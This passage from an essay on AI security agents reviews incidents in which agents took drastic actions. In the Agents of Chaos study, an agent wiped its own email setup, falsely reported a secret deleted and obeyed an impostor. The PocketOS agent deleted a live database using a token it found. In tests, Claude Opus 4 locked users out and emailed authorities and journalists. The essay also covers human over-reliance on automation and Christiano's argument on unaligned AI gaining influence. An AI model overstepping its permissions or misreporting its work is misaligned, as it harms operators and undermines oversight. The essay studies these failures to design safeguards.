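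After testing, the agent can install the patch on a few servers and withdraw it automatically if errors increase. This works for failures that produce errors, like Cloudflare's, but Patch A would produce none. Customers would see their receipts, monitoring would show no errors, and the company would record the flaw as fixed while attackers could still reach its keys. Someone who did not write the patch, whether a person or a separate agent, should spend some time trying to bypass it before the company removes the temporary firewall rule.

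## Disproportionate action: agents that damage what they were asked to protect

An agent does too little if its patch blocks only one version of an attack, but agents can also do far too much and damage the operator's systems without any help from an attacker. An action is proportionate if it does less harm than it prevents and no milder action would work nearly as well. In the three cases below, agents took drastic steps that were hard to justify on that test. The agents were a personal assistant, a coding agent and an agent that managed documents in a simulated company. None was a security product, but they had powers that security agents also need, such as running commands, deleting data and locking people out.

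### A secret and an email account

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers tried to break six working agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a memory, a schedule, messaging accounts and tools. Each agent had a virtual machine and an email account, and talked to people on the messaging service Discord. Each had an owner, but other researchers in the same channels could also give it requests. OpenClaw's security advice warns against sharing an agent this way. The team had also removed the usual limits on tools, so the agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions.

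One agent, Ash, used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to Chris Wendler. Natalie Shapira, who did not own it, asked it to keep a made-up password secret, and it agreed. It then announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply only by email, which revealed that there was a secret.

Shapira asked the agent Ash to delete the email about the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting messages. She kept pressing, and Ash looked for other methods, including a reset of the whole email account. She asked for the reset, approved it after Ash described it as a "nuclear" solution, and approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped the email setup on its machine and reported that the reset was complete.

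The reset did not protect the secret, because it removed only the software and settings on Ash's machine and left the messages with the email provider, Proton. Wendler found the email there, although Ash had claimed that the secret was gone. Ash could not use its email until Wendler reinstalled the software by hand. The next day, when Wendler asked it to summarise the previous day in a post, Ash wrote about the secret on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

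The *Agents of Chaos* website exaggerates the damage by claiming that the agent destroyed its mail server. Wendler lost an installation that had taken a long time to set up, but no messages. The reset was still disproportionate because it harmed the owner and achieved nothing.

### Pursuing one priority without the others

Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could have asked Shapira to change the password, which would have made the email harmless. An agent that considers only secrecy has no reason to prefer this to a reset, since both appear to protect the secret. If Ash had given even a little weight to its owner's need for email, it would have chosen the password change.

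A security agent's choice is often harder, because the milder action may also be less effective. Suppose the payment company's agent has found the intruder using the backup account, and a break-in would cost $2 million. All figures here are invented.

| Action | Chance of stopping the intruder | Expected loss from the intrusion | Loss from disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the backup account | 90% | $200,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |
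| Isolate the payment server | 95% | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Shut down the whole payment network | 99% | $20,000 | $300,000 | $320,000 |

An agent told only to stop intruders will shut down the network. Compared with isolating the server, a shutdown saves the company $80,000 in expected losses from the intrusion but adds $280,000 in disruption, so an agent that counts both kinds of loss will isolate the server. But if the company overstated the losses from disruption tenfold, the agent would only disable the account, leaving the intruder a 10% chance of success.

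Ash may not have put secrecy above everything else. Shapira asked for the reset and approved it twice, so the agent may have given in to a persistent person. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the episode doesn't prove a conflict between values. In other episodes, the agents did most of what people other than their owners asked. For example, after one researcher said he was running late, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him.

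The study also can't show how often agents fail, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example to establish each. The same agents sometimes behaved well. According to the website, Ash rejected more than 14 prompt injection attempts.

### PocketOS and the reach of a deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using an AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe a startup's database*, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. The volume held the live database, and one command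 deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is an account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent had found an API token, a key that lets software issue commands to Railway, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete disks. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

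Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026). Crane's early statements about permanent losses are now out of date, but his customers still lost a working Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This explanation is the only evidence that the agent made that assumption, and it is weak evidence because a language model can write a plausible explanation without reporting what actually led to its action. The models in the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* study invented innocent causes for changes to their own text.

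Whatever the reason for the command, the agent could have avoided the damage by checking which environment used the volume. The payment company's agent could make a similar mistake by disabling the backup account to protect one server without finding out that 40 others relied on it. A record of which systems depend on each account would help, provided the agent has to check it before acting.

Ash made the opposite mistake about how far its action reached, reporting that the secret was deleted everywhere when it had changed only its own machine. In security, that kind of error can leave an intruder with access. An agent might remove a stolen password from one server and report the theft resolved while the password still works on every other server.

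PocketOS had also given its agent safety rules. The agent later quoted one that banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. The rule didn't literally cover deleting a disk at Railway, but a sensible programmer would see that the reason for it applied. Crane concludes that a vendor can't rely on written instructions alone, because nothing forces a model to follow them.

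### Authority that nobody gave

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a different route to drastic action. Testers put the model in simulated situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it something like "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently locked users out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement.

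In one test, the model managed information for an invented drug company. While answering a user's simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed two US government addresses and copied in a third, along with a news organisation. It signed the message as the company's clinical data analyst.

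The model's instructions told it to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. Contacting a journalist is a broad but not absurd reading of that instruction, so the operator who wrote it shares the blame. Anthropic says such whistleblowing may be appropriate in principle, but warns that the model could get it wrong if its information is incomplete or misleading.

That risk is high for a security agent, because intruders often use stolen accounts. Suppose the payment company tells its agent to act boldly against insider theft, and the agent sees a manager's account copying customer records at night. If an intruder has the manager's password, disabling the account is a sound response, but reporting the manager to the police would accuse an innocent person, and the company could not take the accusation back.

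Anthropic also used an automated classifier to look for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. Across 414 test conversations, it found 58 for Claude Opus 4 (14%), compared with 36 for Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time. Many of the conversations were designed to provoke unusual behaviour, so the difference between the models is more informative than the figures themselves, which don't predict how often such actions would occur in real work.

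PocketOS's agent also treated access as permission. Crane had asked it to work on the staging environment. A working key it found in another file let it delete a disk, but he had not consented to that. Ash asked for consent twice, but it asked the person who wanted the email deleted rather than the owner whose email account was at risk.

An approval step therefore needs a reliable way to identify the approver. In another test, a researcher changed his Discord display name to the owner's. In a new channel, Ash accepted him as its owner, overwrote its own instruction files and reassigned administrator access. Two other agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and warned that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would also have controlled. The payment company's approval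 software should verify who is responsible for a server, instead of leaving the agent to infer this from a conversation.

### What later system cards report

Newer models appear to take destructive actions less often. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from a test of destructive actions on production systems. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model PocketOS was using) 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Even at the lowest rate, an agent that met 500 similar situations in a year would still fail about four times.

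Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive as it took them. If that is right, teaching a model which actions are forbidden won't be enough to prevent them. For Claude Opus 5, released the following month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "no new concerning alignment properties". None of these findings measures how often a newer model would lock out a user or contact the authorities.

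### Whether permissions and undo are enough

Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that the PocketOS deletion was a failure of access control. On this view, operators should stop relying on an agent's judgement and restrict what it can do, as they would to contain an agent deceived by prompt injection. They should also make its actions reversible.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the route that programs use, took effect immediately. Railway responded by adding the same delay to the API. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the aim is to prevent "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from destroying data with a single request.

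The old design was a known hazard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. People could lose a database this way without any AI involved, and the new delay protects them too.

Railway and Crane disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. As he describes them, these tokens can limit a program to one project or environment, but they don't limit what it can do there. A token limited to the live environment might therefore still have let an agent delete the live database, even if its owner only wanted it to manage web addresses.

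The three cases respond differently to the two remedies.

| Drastic action | Could narrower permissions prevent it? | Could a 48-hour undo repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wipes its email setup | Yes, by blocking changes to the setup | Yes |
| PocketOS's agent deletes the database | Yes, with a token only for web addresses | Yes, apart from the time offline |
| Claude Opus 4 emails regulators and journalists | Yes, by allowing only internal addresses | No |
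| Claude Opus 4 locks users out | Yes, but a security agent needs this power | Partly, since users still lose working time |

The argument is convincing for PocketOS. A coding agent working on a test system had no need to delete live disks, so removing that power would not have hindered its work. The argument is much less convincing for a security agent. The payment company wants its agent to disable accounts and isolate servers, and permission to isolate a server covers healthy servers as well as compromised ones. The agent still has to judge which servers are compromised and whether a milder step would be enough.

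An undo function also helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because the loss had stopped his business. But if an agent deleted old security logs instead of a live database on a Friday afternoon, the staff might not find out until Monday, after the 48-hour undo period had ended. The payment company should have a person review each pending deletion before it becomes final, particularly since an agent can wrongly report success, as Ash did.

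Delayed deletion can also confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another thread on Railway's forum, a customer complained that volumes remained after the system reported them deleted. Railway replied automatically that the volumes were in the 48-hour retention period. An agent that mistook this delay for a failure might try something more drastic, so the system should report the deletion as pending.

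Restrictions can even encourage disproportionate action if they block a mild option but allow a drastic one. Ash couldn't delete one email, but it could wipe its entire email setup. The payment company should check that its agent has a milder alternative to each drastic action it may take. An agent that can isolate a server should also be able to end a single session or disable a single account. Otherwise, it may take the server offline because it has no smaller step.

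## Human supervisors who trust too much: from Patriot batteries to security operations centres

Many of the safeguards discussed so far depend on a person refusing an agent's bad request. The US Army had people in that role at its Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003, but Patriot missiles still shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a useful precedent because people were supervising an automated defence that often had to act too quickly for them to control each step. It was not AI in the modern sense, since it followed engagement rules adapted from an anti-missile system of the early 1970s.

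### Two aircraft over Iraq

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on such systems for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for fighting the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

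In the first incident, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew shot the aircraft down. Commanders then wanted a second check before firing again, so they put the launchers on standby, but they left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but one fired automatically. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

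The commanders had therefore added an approval step, and it failed because the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would count as approval.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries often lacked data from other radars. Operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have made sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

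This is the base-rate problem that affects malware scanners. If Patriot had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have reported about ten false missiles, more than the number of real ones. It did well against the real missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US units (18%) were against friendly aircraft.

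The crews were badly prepared to notice such mistakes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced their experience and training, and its own inquiry later criticised an emphasis on "rote drills". Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this information never reached the training courses. The inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the "ready" order because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

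*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses the Patriot incidents as one of its four cases, puts more weight on how the armed forces buy and develop software. Its explanation is compatible with Hawley's, which traces the crews' misplaced trust to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Supervisors have little reason to doubt a machine if nobody has explained when it tends to be wrong.

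### Trusting too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation and "disuse" to mean ignoring or switching off automation that works. Hawley applies the term "misuse" to the Patriot crews. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause disuse. If the payment company's agent raises twenty false alarms in a week, an analyst may well ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

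A supervisor who relies too much on an automated system can accept wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of a clean server. The supervisor can also miss anything the system fails to flag. An analyst who checks only the sign-ins an agent has flagged will not see a malicious one that it wrongly passed.

The Air Force responded to the second Patriot incident with something close to disuse. It banned Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get authorisation first, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came.

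### Seventy-two seconds for each action

Suppose the payment company's agent requests 400 actions during an eight-hour shift, and one analyst has to approve each of them. Without breaks, the analyst has 72 seconds per action to read the request, look at the evidence and decide. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one analyst can do 48 in a shift, and the company would need nine analysts to check everything.

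When errors are rare, the analyst also has little reason to check carefully. If 1% of the requests are wrong, an analyst who approves all 400 without reading them will be right 396 times. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a bad request appears about once every two and a half days. An Army general described the same difficulty after the Patriot incidents as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens.

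Requests also tend to arrive together, because an attack affects many machines. If the agent asks to isolate 40 machines at once and the analyst spends 72 seconds on each request, the last one waits 48 minutes for a decision. The analyst will feel pressure to approve the whole batch at the time when a mistaken batch would do the most damage.

A language model's explanations can make people worse at checking its answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. If the agent attributes a sign-in to an approved test and links to the calendar entry, the analyst can confirm this in seconds. Three fluent paragraphs on why the sign-in looks normal may be more persuasive but much harder to check. No explanation will help with an outcome that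 people can't judge even with unlimited time, such as the perfectly disguised theft from the SmartVault.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a simple data-labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An approval screen with one large "approve" button and a long form for refusals would give supervisors the same incentive to accept an agent's mistakes.

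A model that agrees with its user adds another risk. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) gave novices a problem-solving task and two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. In interactions involving misconceptions, unhelpful over-reliance occurred 47.4% of the time with the agreeable chatbot and 3% of the time with the other. Most participants (71%) didn't notice the difference in behaviour. An analyst who asks an agent "This is just the backup test, isn't it?" may similarly get their own guess back in more convincing words.

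### Experiments in which the AI was sometimes wrong

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify phishing emails or network intrusions. Participants worked without help either first or last, and with a language model the rest of the time. None were professional analysts, although everyone in the intrusion group was studying or researching cybersecurity. The phishing group used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and the intrusion group used GPT-4.

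| | Phishing emails | Network intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 24 |
| Precision: AI alone, person alone, together | 0.60, 0.73, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.73, 0.78 |
| Recall: AI alone, person alone, together | 1.00, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.50, 0.59, 0.75 |
| Cases where a person dropped a wrong answer for the AI's right one | 14 | 14 |
| Cases where a person dropped a right answer for the AI's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
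| Cases where a person kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

Overall, the AI's advice helped. People ignored good advice in 14 cases and followed bad advice against their own correct judgement in eight, so under-reliance was the more common error. But the AI was seldom wrong, so people had few chances to follow bad advice. The published percentages suggest that it gave about 12 wrong answers in the phishing task and about six in the intrusion task. If so, wrong answers changed a correct judgement about a quarter of the time with familiar emails and nearly every time with unfamiliar network data. These numbers are too small to establish a rate, but they suggest that people are more easily misled on unfamiliar tasks, where they most need help.

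In the phishing task, the odds that a participant followed the AI's advice were nearly five times as high when the AI stated its verdict definitively. Participants also followed confident answers that were wrong. Deferring to a confident model would be sensible if it were confident only when it was right.

Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance on AI without removing it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 AI-supported judgements about whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. The AI's advice changed their answer 67 times, 29 times for the better and 38 times for the worse. The study reports the 38 harmful changes as an automation bias rate of 7%, but this is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must have been higher when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.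 Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on easy identification tasks. When the AI was wrong, the cadets' odds of following it were about 60% lower than the public's, after adjusting for differences such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

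Nine of the studies reviewed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias and four did not. The four that did not had all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. A professional analyst might therefore do better than Tariq and colleagues' volunteers. But a pathologist who knows a study is testing their judgement is also likely to be more careful than an analyst approving the 300th request of a night shift.

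### Ten months in a working security operations centre

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 usable queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 during real work between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts used the model in a browser, and it could not access eSentire's internal systems or take action.

In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, typically what a command from an investigation did. In another 22% they asked for help with writing, and in only about 4% they asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts wanted evidence and kept the decision for themselves.

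The records support the first part of this conclusion better than the second. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour, so the analyst could receive something close to a verdict without asking for one. If that explanation was wrong, it could have misled the analyst even though the analyst made the final decision. The logs contain what analysts typed but no record of what they checked before acting.

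Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the model's accuracy or whether investigations became faster or better. The analysts were also volunteers, and one sent roughly a sixth of the queries. Some reacted strongly to errors, and one left after two wrong answers in a row, but two others carried on despite apparent mistakes. Continued use could mean that analysts had learned when to trust the model, or that they had stopped noticing its errors. CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, plans a follow-up using two years of data and analysts' own accounts, according to its *AI cybersecurity study*.

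An agent that writes its own incident reports would depend even more on careful readers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model took less effort and were easier to read.

Analysts know about the danger of over-reliance. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and Horstmann (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations. The interviewees attributed the limits of language models less to the models than to their own centres' lack of preparation and to human factors that encourage over-reliance. They still wanted to adopt the models, partly because competitive pressure left them few alternatives. Interviews can't show how often over-reliance happens, but these suggest that warning analysts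 about it won't be enough to prevent it.

### Wrong advice at Meta, March 2026

An agent can cause harm through a person even when it can't make the harmful change itself. In March 2026, a Meta engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission. The answer was wrong, and according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee acted on it and exposed large amounts of company data to engineers not authorised to see it.

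Sumsub (2026) reports that the exposure, which included user data, lasted roughly two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, but told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled".

The agent was at fault for posting without permission, but a person made the change. Public accounts don't establish how carefully the employee checked the advice, so this may have been over-reliance or a mistake that careful checking would also have missed. Either way, a rule that agents may only advise would not have prevented the exposure. A preview listing everyone who would gain access might have, because the employee could have seen the problem without judging the agent's reasoning.

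### Whether approval is only a formality

Based on Patriot, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley had recommended much the same in his 2007 report, but by 2017 he was more pessimistic. US policy already required "positive human control" of such weapons, and in his experience this could mean little more than a "warm body" at the controls. Hawley argues that if a crew lacks the training to question an automated system, the system is in practice fully automatic.

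The same argument applies to an analyst who has 72 seconds to review each request. The company can say that a person approved every action and can blame that person after an accident, but the approvals may have prevented very little.

People also catch machines' mistakes. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, the AI alone had a precision of 0.60, and people working with it reached 0.77, so they must have rejected many of its false alarms. Experts caught many faulty patches in the tests after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and Cloudflare's engineers quickly reversed the change that caused their outage.

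These successes happened under much better conditions than the analyst's. The patch reviewers spent roughly 45 minutes on each flaw, a pace at which the analyst could review only ten actions in a shift. Cloudflare's engineers had obvious error messages to guide them. Human approval can prevent harm, but reviewers need time and evidence, which an analyst facing 400 requests a day doesn't have.

### Three ways to use a supervisor's time

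The payment company can choose which actions its analyst reviews. Suppose 20 of the 400 actions in a shift are irreversible, such as wiping a disk, and the analyst spends all eight hours on reviews.

| Arrangement | Reviews per shift | Time for each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 400 | 72 seconds | Checks are shallow, and urgent containment has to wait |
| Approve only irreversible actions | 20 | 24 minutes | Nobody reviews the other 380 |
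| Audit a random sample afterwards | 40 | 12 minutes | Errors have already taken effect |

Requiring an analyst to approve every action makes sense while an agent is new and handles only a few requests a day. At 400 requests a day, containment is slow and the checks are still poor. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions focuses the analyst's time on decisions where a mistake would do permanent damage. It also slows the response only slightly, since the agent can usually isolate a machine first and wait for permission to wipe it.

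The agent shouldn't decide which of its actions are irreversible. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed list of those actions, and the company can use the decision threshold from the malware example to choose which reversible actions the agent may take alone. The list also has to account for actions that are reversible only in theory. For instance, an analyst can reopen a closed alert, but nobody will without a reason to look at it again.

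Audits provide that reason. The company could split the shift into 20 approvals and 20 audits, with 12 minutes for each. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong and the analyst recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one is 18% after one shift (20 audits) and 87% after ten (200 audits). Auditing therefore takes a long time to find common faults and is poorly suited to finding rare, disastrous ones. But it does measure the agent's reliability, which approvals alone can't do if the analyst approves nearly everything. The company could take more of its sample from closed alerts, where a missed intrusion is most likely to stay hidden.

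None of the studies above compared these arrangements in a security operations centre, so the case for combining approvals with audits rests mostly on arithmetic. There is better evidence on how to conduct each review. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Singh and colleagues note that such methods can also make people ignore good advice. An analyst with 12 minutes per request has time to look at the evidence, write down a decision and then read the agent's reasons, but with 72 seconds this process would become a formality.

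The company can also test its supervisors by adding a few requests that it knows to be wrong, without letting them take effect. If analysts approve nine out of ten of these, the approval step offers little protection, even if the analysts appear diligent. The F/A-18 incident is a reason to test the commands as well, to check that an order meant only to prepare an action cannot authorise it.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

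A supervisor who rarely does the work may lose the ability to judge it. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". Hawley describes a similar loss among pilots who depend too much on automated flight controls, and adds that simulators can't easily recreate the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene.

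We don't yet know whether security analysts lose skill in this way, but there is good reason to worry, because junior analysts learn partly by triaging routine alerts, the work that companies are quickest to give to agents. A company could save money on triage for several years and then find that nobody on the night shift has ever investigated an alert alone.

AI might also help people learn. In Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, participants who started with the AI did better when they later worked alone. But each person saw only six emails, and those who started alone also improved, so ordinary practice may explain much of the gain. *Trusting the Tool* cites a less encouraging study of office work, in which fluent assistance made people feel they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

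The payment company could have each analyst triage a random share of alerts every week without seeing the agent's verdict. This would keep the analysts in practice and give the company independent verdicts to compare with the agent's. It would also take some of the time the company bought the agent to save.

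## Aligned AI against hostile AI: Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

Even well-trained analysts can't keep pace with an attacker who issues 1,500 commands an hour. One hope is that aligned AI systems, which try to do what the people they serve want, will hold off unaligned ones, which pursue some other aim.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano examined what this hope depends on. Christiano, who later co-wrote the SmartVault report, was writing about who will control the long-run future, but several of the weaknesses he found also apply to control of a payment server.

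### Using an opponent's strategy

Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, in which the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the 100 competitors can expect 1% of the eventual influence, so the humans together can expect 99%.

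The argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that each human group can be as effective as the AI. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, as they can with money. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI that only wants to make paperclips can start making them at once.

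The name comes from a proof in game theory that applies to games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow that strategy as if they were the second player. If the strategy ever called for the square they had already marked, they could mark any other free square. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. The players can't both win, so the second player has no such strategy.

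The proof works only because both players have the same moves and an extra move does no harm. It shows what a player could achieve but doesn't identify the moves needed. Similarly, Christiano expects an aligned AI to find a plan as good as its rival's by using an equally good method of planning, rather than by watching the rival and copying it.

The strategy-stealing assumption is plausible for most ways of gathering resources. If an unaligned AI can make money from an investment, an aligned AI can make the same investment and put the profit in its owner's account. A majority also has an advantage in strategies that depend on allies, because more people share its values. A large majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful.

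What copying means for the payment company is less clear. Breaking into the attacker's computers wouldn't protect customers' card data. The nearest equivalent is to search its own network for flaws as an attacker would and repair them before the attacker can use them. The company can copy the search, but unlike the attacker, it also has to make repairs without interrupting sales.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

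Christiano doesn't believe the assumption is strictly true. He considers it a good enough approximation to reason from, as long as people also study how it could fail.

| Possible failure | Why humans might be unable to match the AI | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | They can build powerful AI but can't align it | The most important failure |
| Value drift | Later generations want different things | Not a major worry |
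| Other alignment problems | Institutions also pursue aims of their own | Real, but less serious than AI alignment |
| Human fragility | Humans need food, health and a habitable planet | Extreme protection is possible but very unwelcome |
| Persuasion as fragility | An enemy can change what an AI's owner wants | Isolation would help, at a high price |
| Asymmetric persuasion | Some values are easier to promote than others | More pressing, because it doesn't require powerful AI |
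| Bargaining | A minority can threaten to destroy everything | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Some agents accept risks that others can't | Probably not a big deal |
| Coordination | Agents with simple, explicit aims combine more easily | Probably manageable |
| Simulations | Civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations | Strange, but no clear reason for failure |
| Other preferences | Humans also spend resources on the present | Mostly a one-time loss |

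In a later review, the researcher TurnTrout called the concept useful but the list of failures a "grab-bag" that needed more discussion of what they had in common. In network defence, many of these failures involve an attacker who can do something the defender is unable or unwilling to do.

### The cost of an aligned defender

If people can't align powerful AI, they can't use it to copy a rival's strategy. For example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips can get more of them by building a smarter AI with the same goal. If people built a smarter AI that they couldn't align, they would only create another rival.

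Even if alignment works, it may make a defender slower, less capable or available later. Researchers often call this disadvantage the alignment tax, and security agents already face something like it. Some of the small models that Li and Zhao tested could no longer finish harmless tasks after being trained to resist planted instructions. In July 2026, providers' filters blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, while no usage policy restrained the attacker.

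The effect of this disadvantage depends on whether it is a one-time loss or continually slows the defenders' growth. If alignment makes every human group 20% less effective, the humans' resources in the 99-to-1 example count as 79.2 instead of 99, and the humans still keep almost 99% of the influence. But if alignment slows growth, so that the humans' resources double every 15 months and the unaligned AI's every 12, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 4% after ten years and reaches half after about 33.

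An attacker can also gain by caring about fewer things. Christiano imagines that the unaligned AI uses all its resources to gain future influence, while humans use only a tenth of theirs. The AI would then end up with nearly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Similarly, if a company has 100 times as much money as a criminal group but spends only 2% of it on security, while the group spends everything on attacks, the company outspends the group only two to one.

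### Goals that are hard to check

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden points out that it is easier to build AI systems and institutions to pursue goals that people can easily check. A thief can check for success by counting the money. Success is harder for the payment company to check, because it wants to prevent theft, keep sales running, preserve evidence and avoid harming other firms. The CAGE defenders showed how much of this a numerical reward can leave out.

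This gives attackers an advantage in improving their agents as well as in directing them. They can run different versions of an agent against thousands of targets and keep the one that steals the most. The company learns for certain that its agent made a mistake only when someone discovers a break-in, and a month with no discovered break-ins could mean either that the defence worked or that nobody noticed the intruder.

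Simple goals also make cooperation easier. Several unaligned AIs could write down an explicit compromise between their aims and pursue it together, while humans would still be arguing about how to govern their pooled resources. Christiano thinks humans have workable answers, such as dividing the proceeds, voting on how to use them, or holding a lottery for control. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was less confident that coordination would be easy, even in the long run.

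### Threats from the side with less to lose

Taylor's argument assumes a fixed total of influence, so that one side's gain is always another's loss. This assumption fails when an agent can threaten to destroy part of the total. Christiano gives the example of a world where 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy this because it would be threatening to destroy what it wants to keep.

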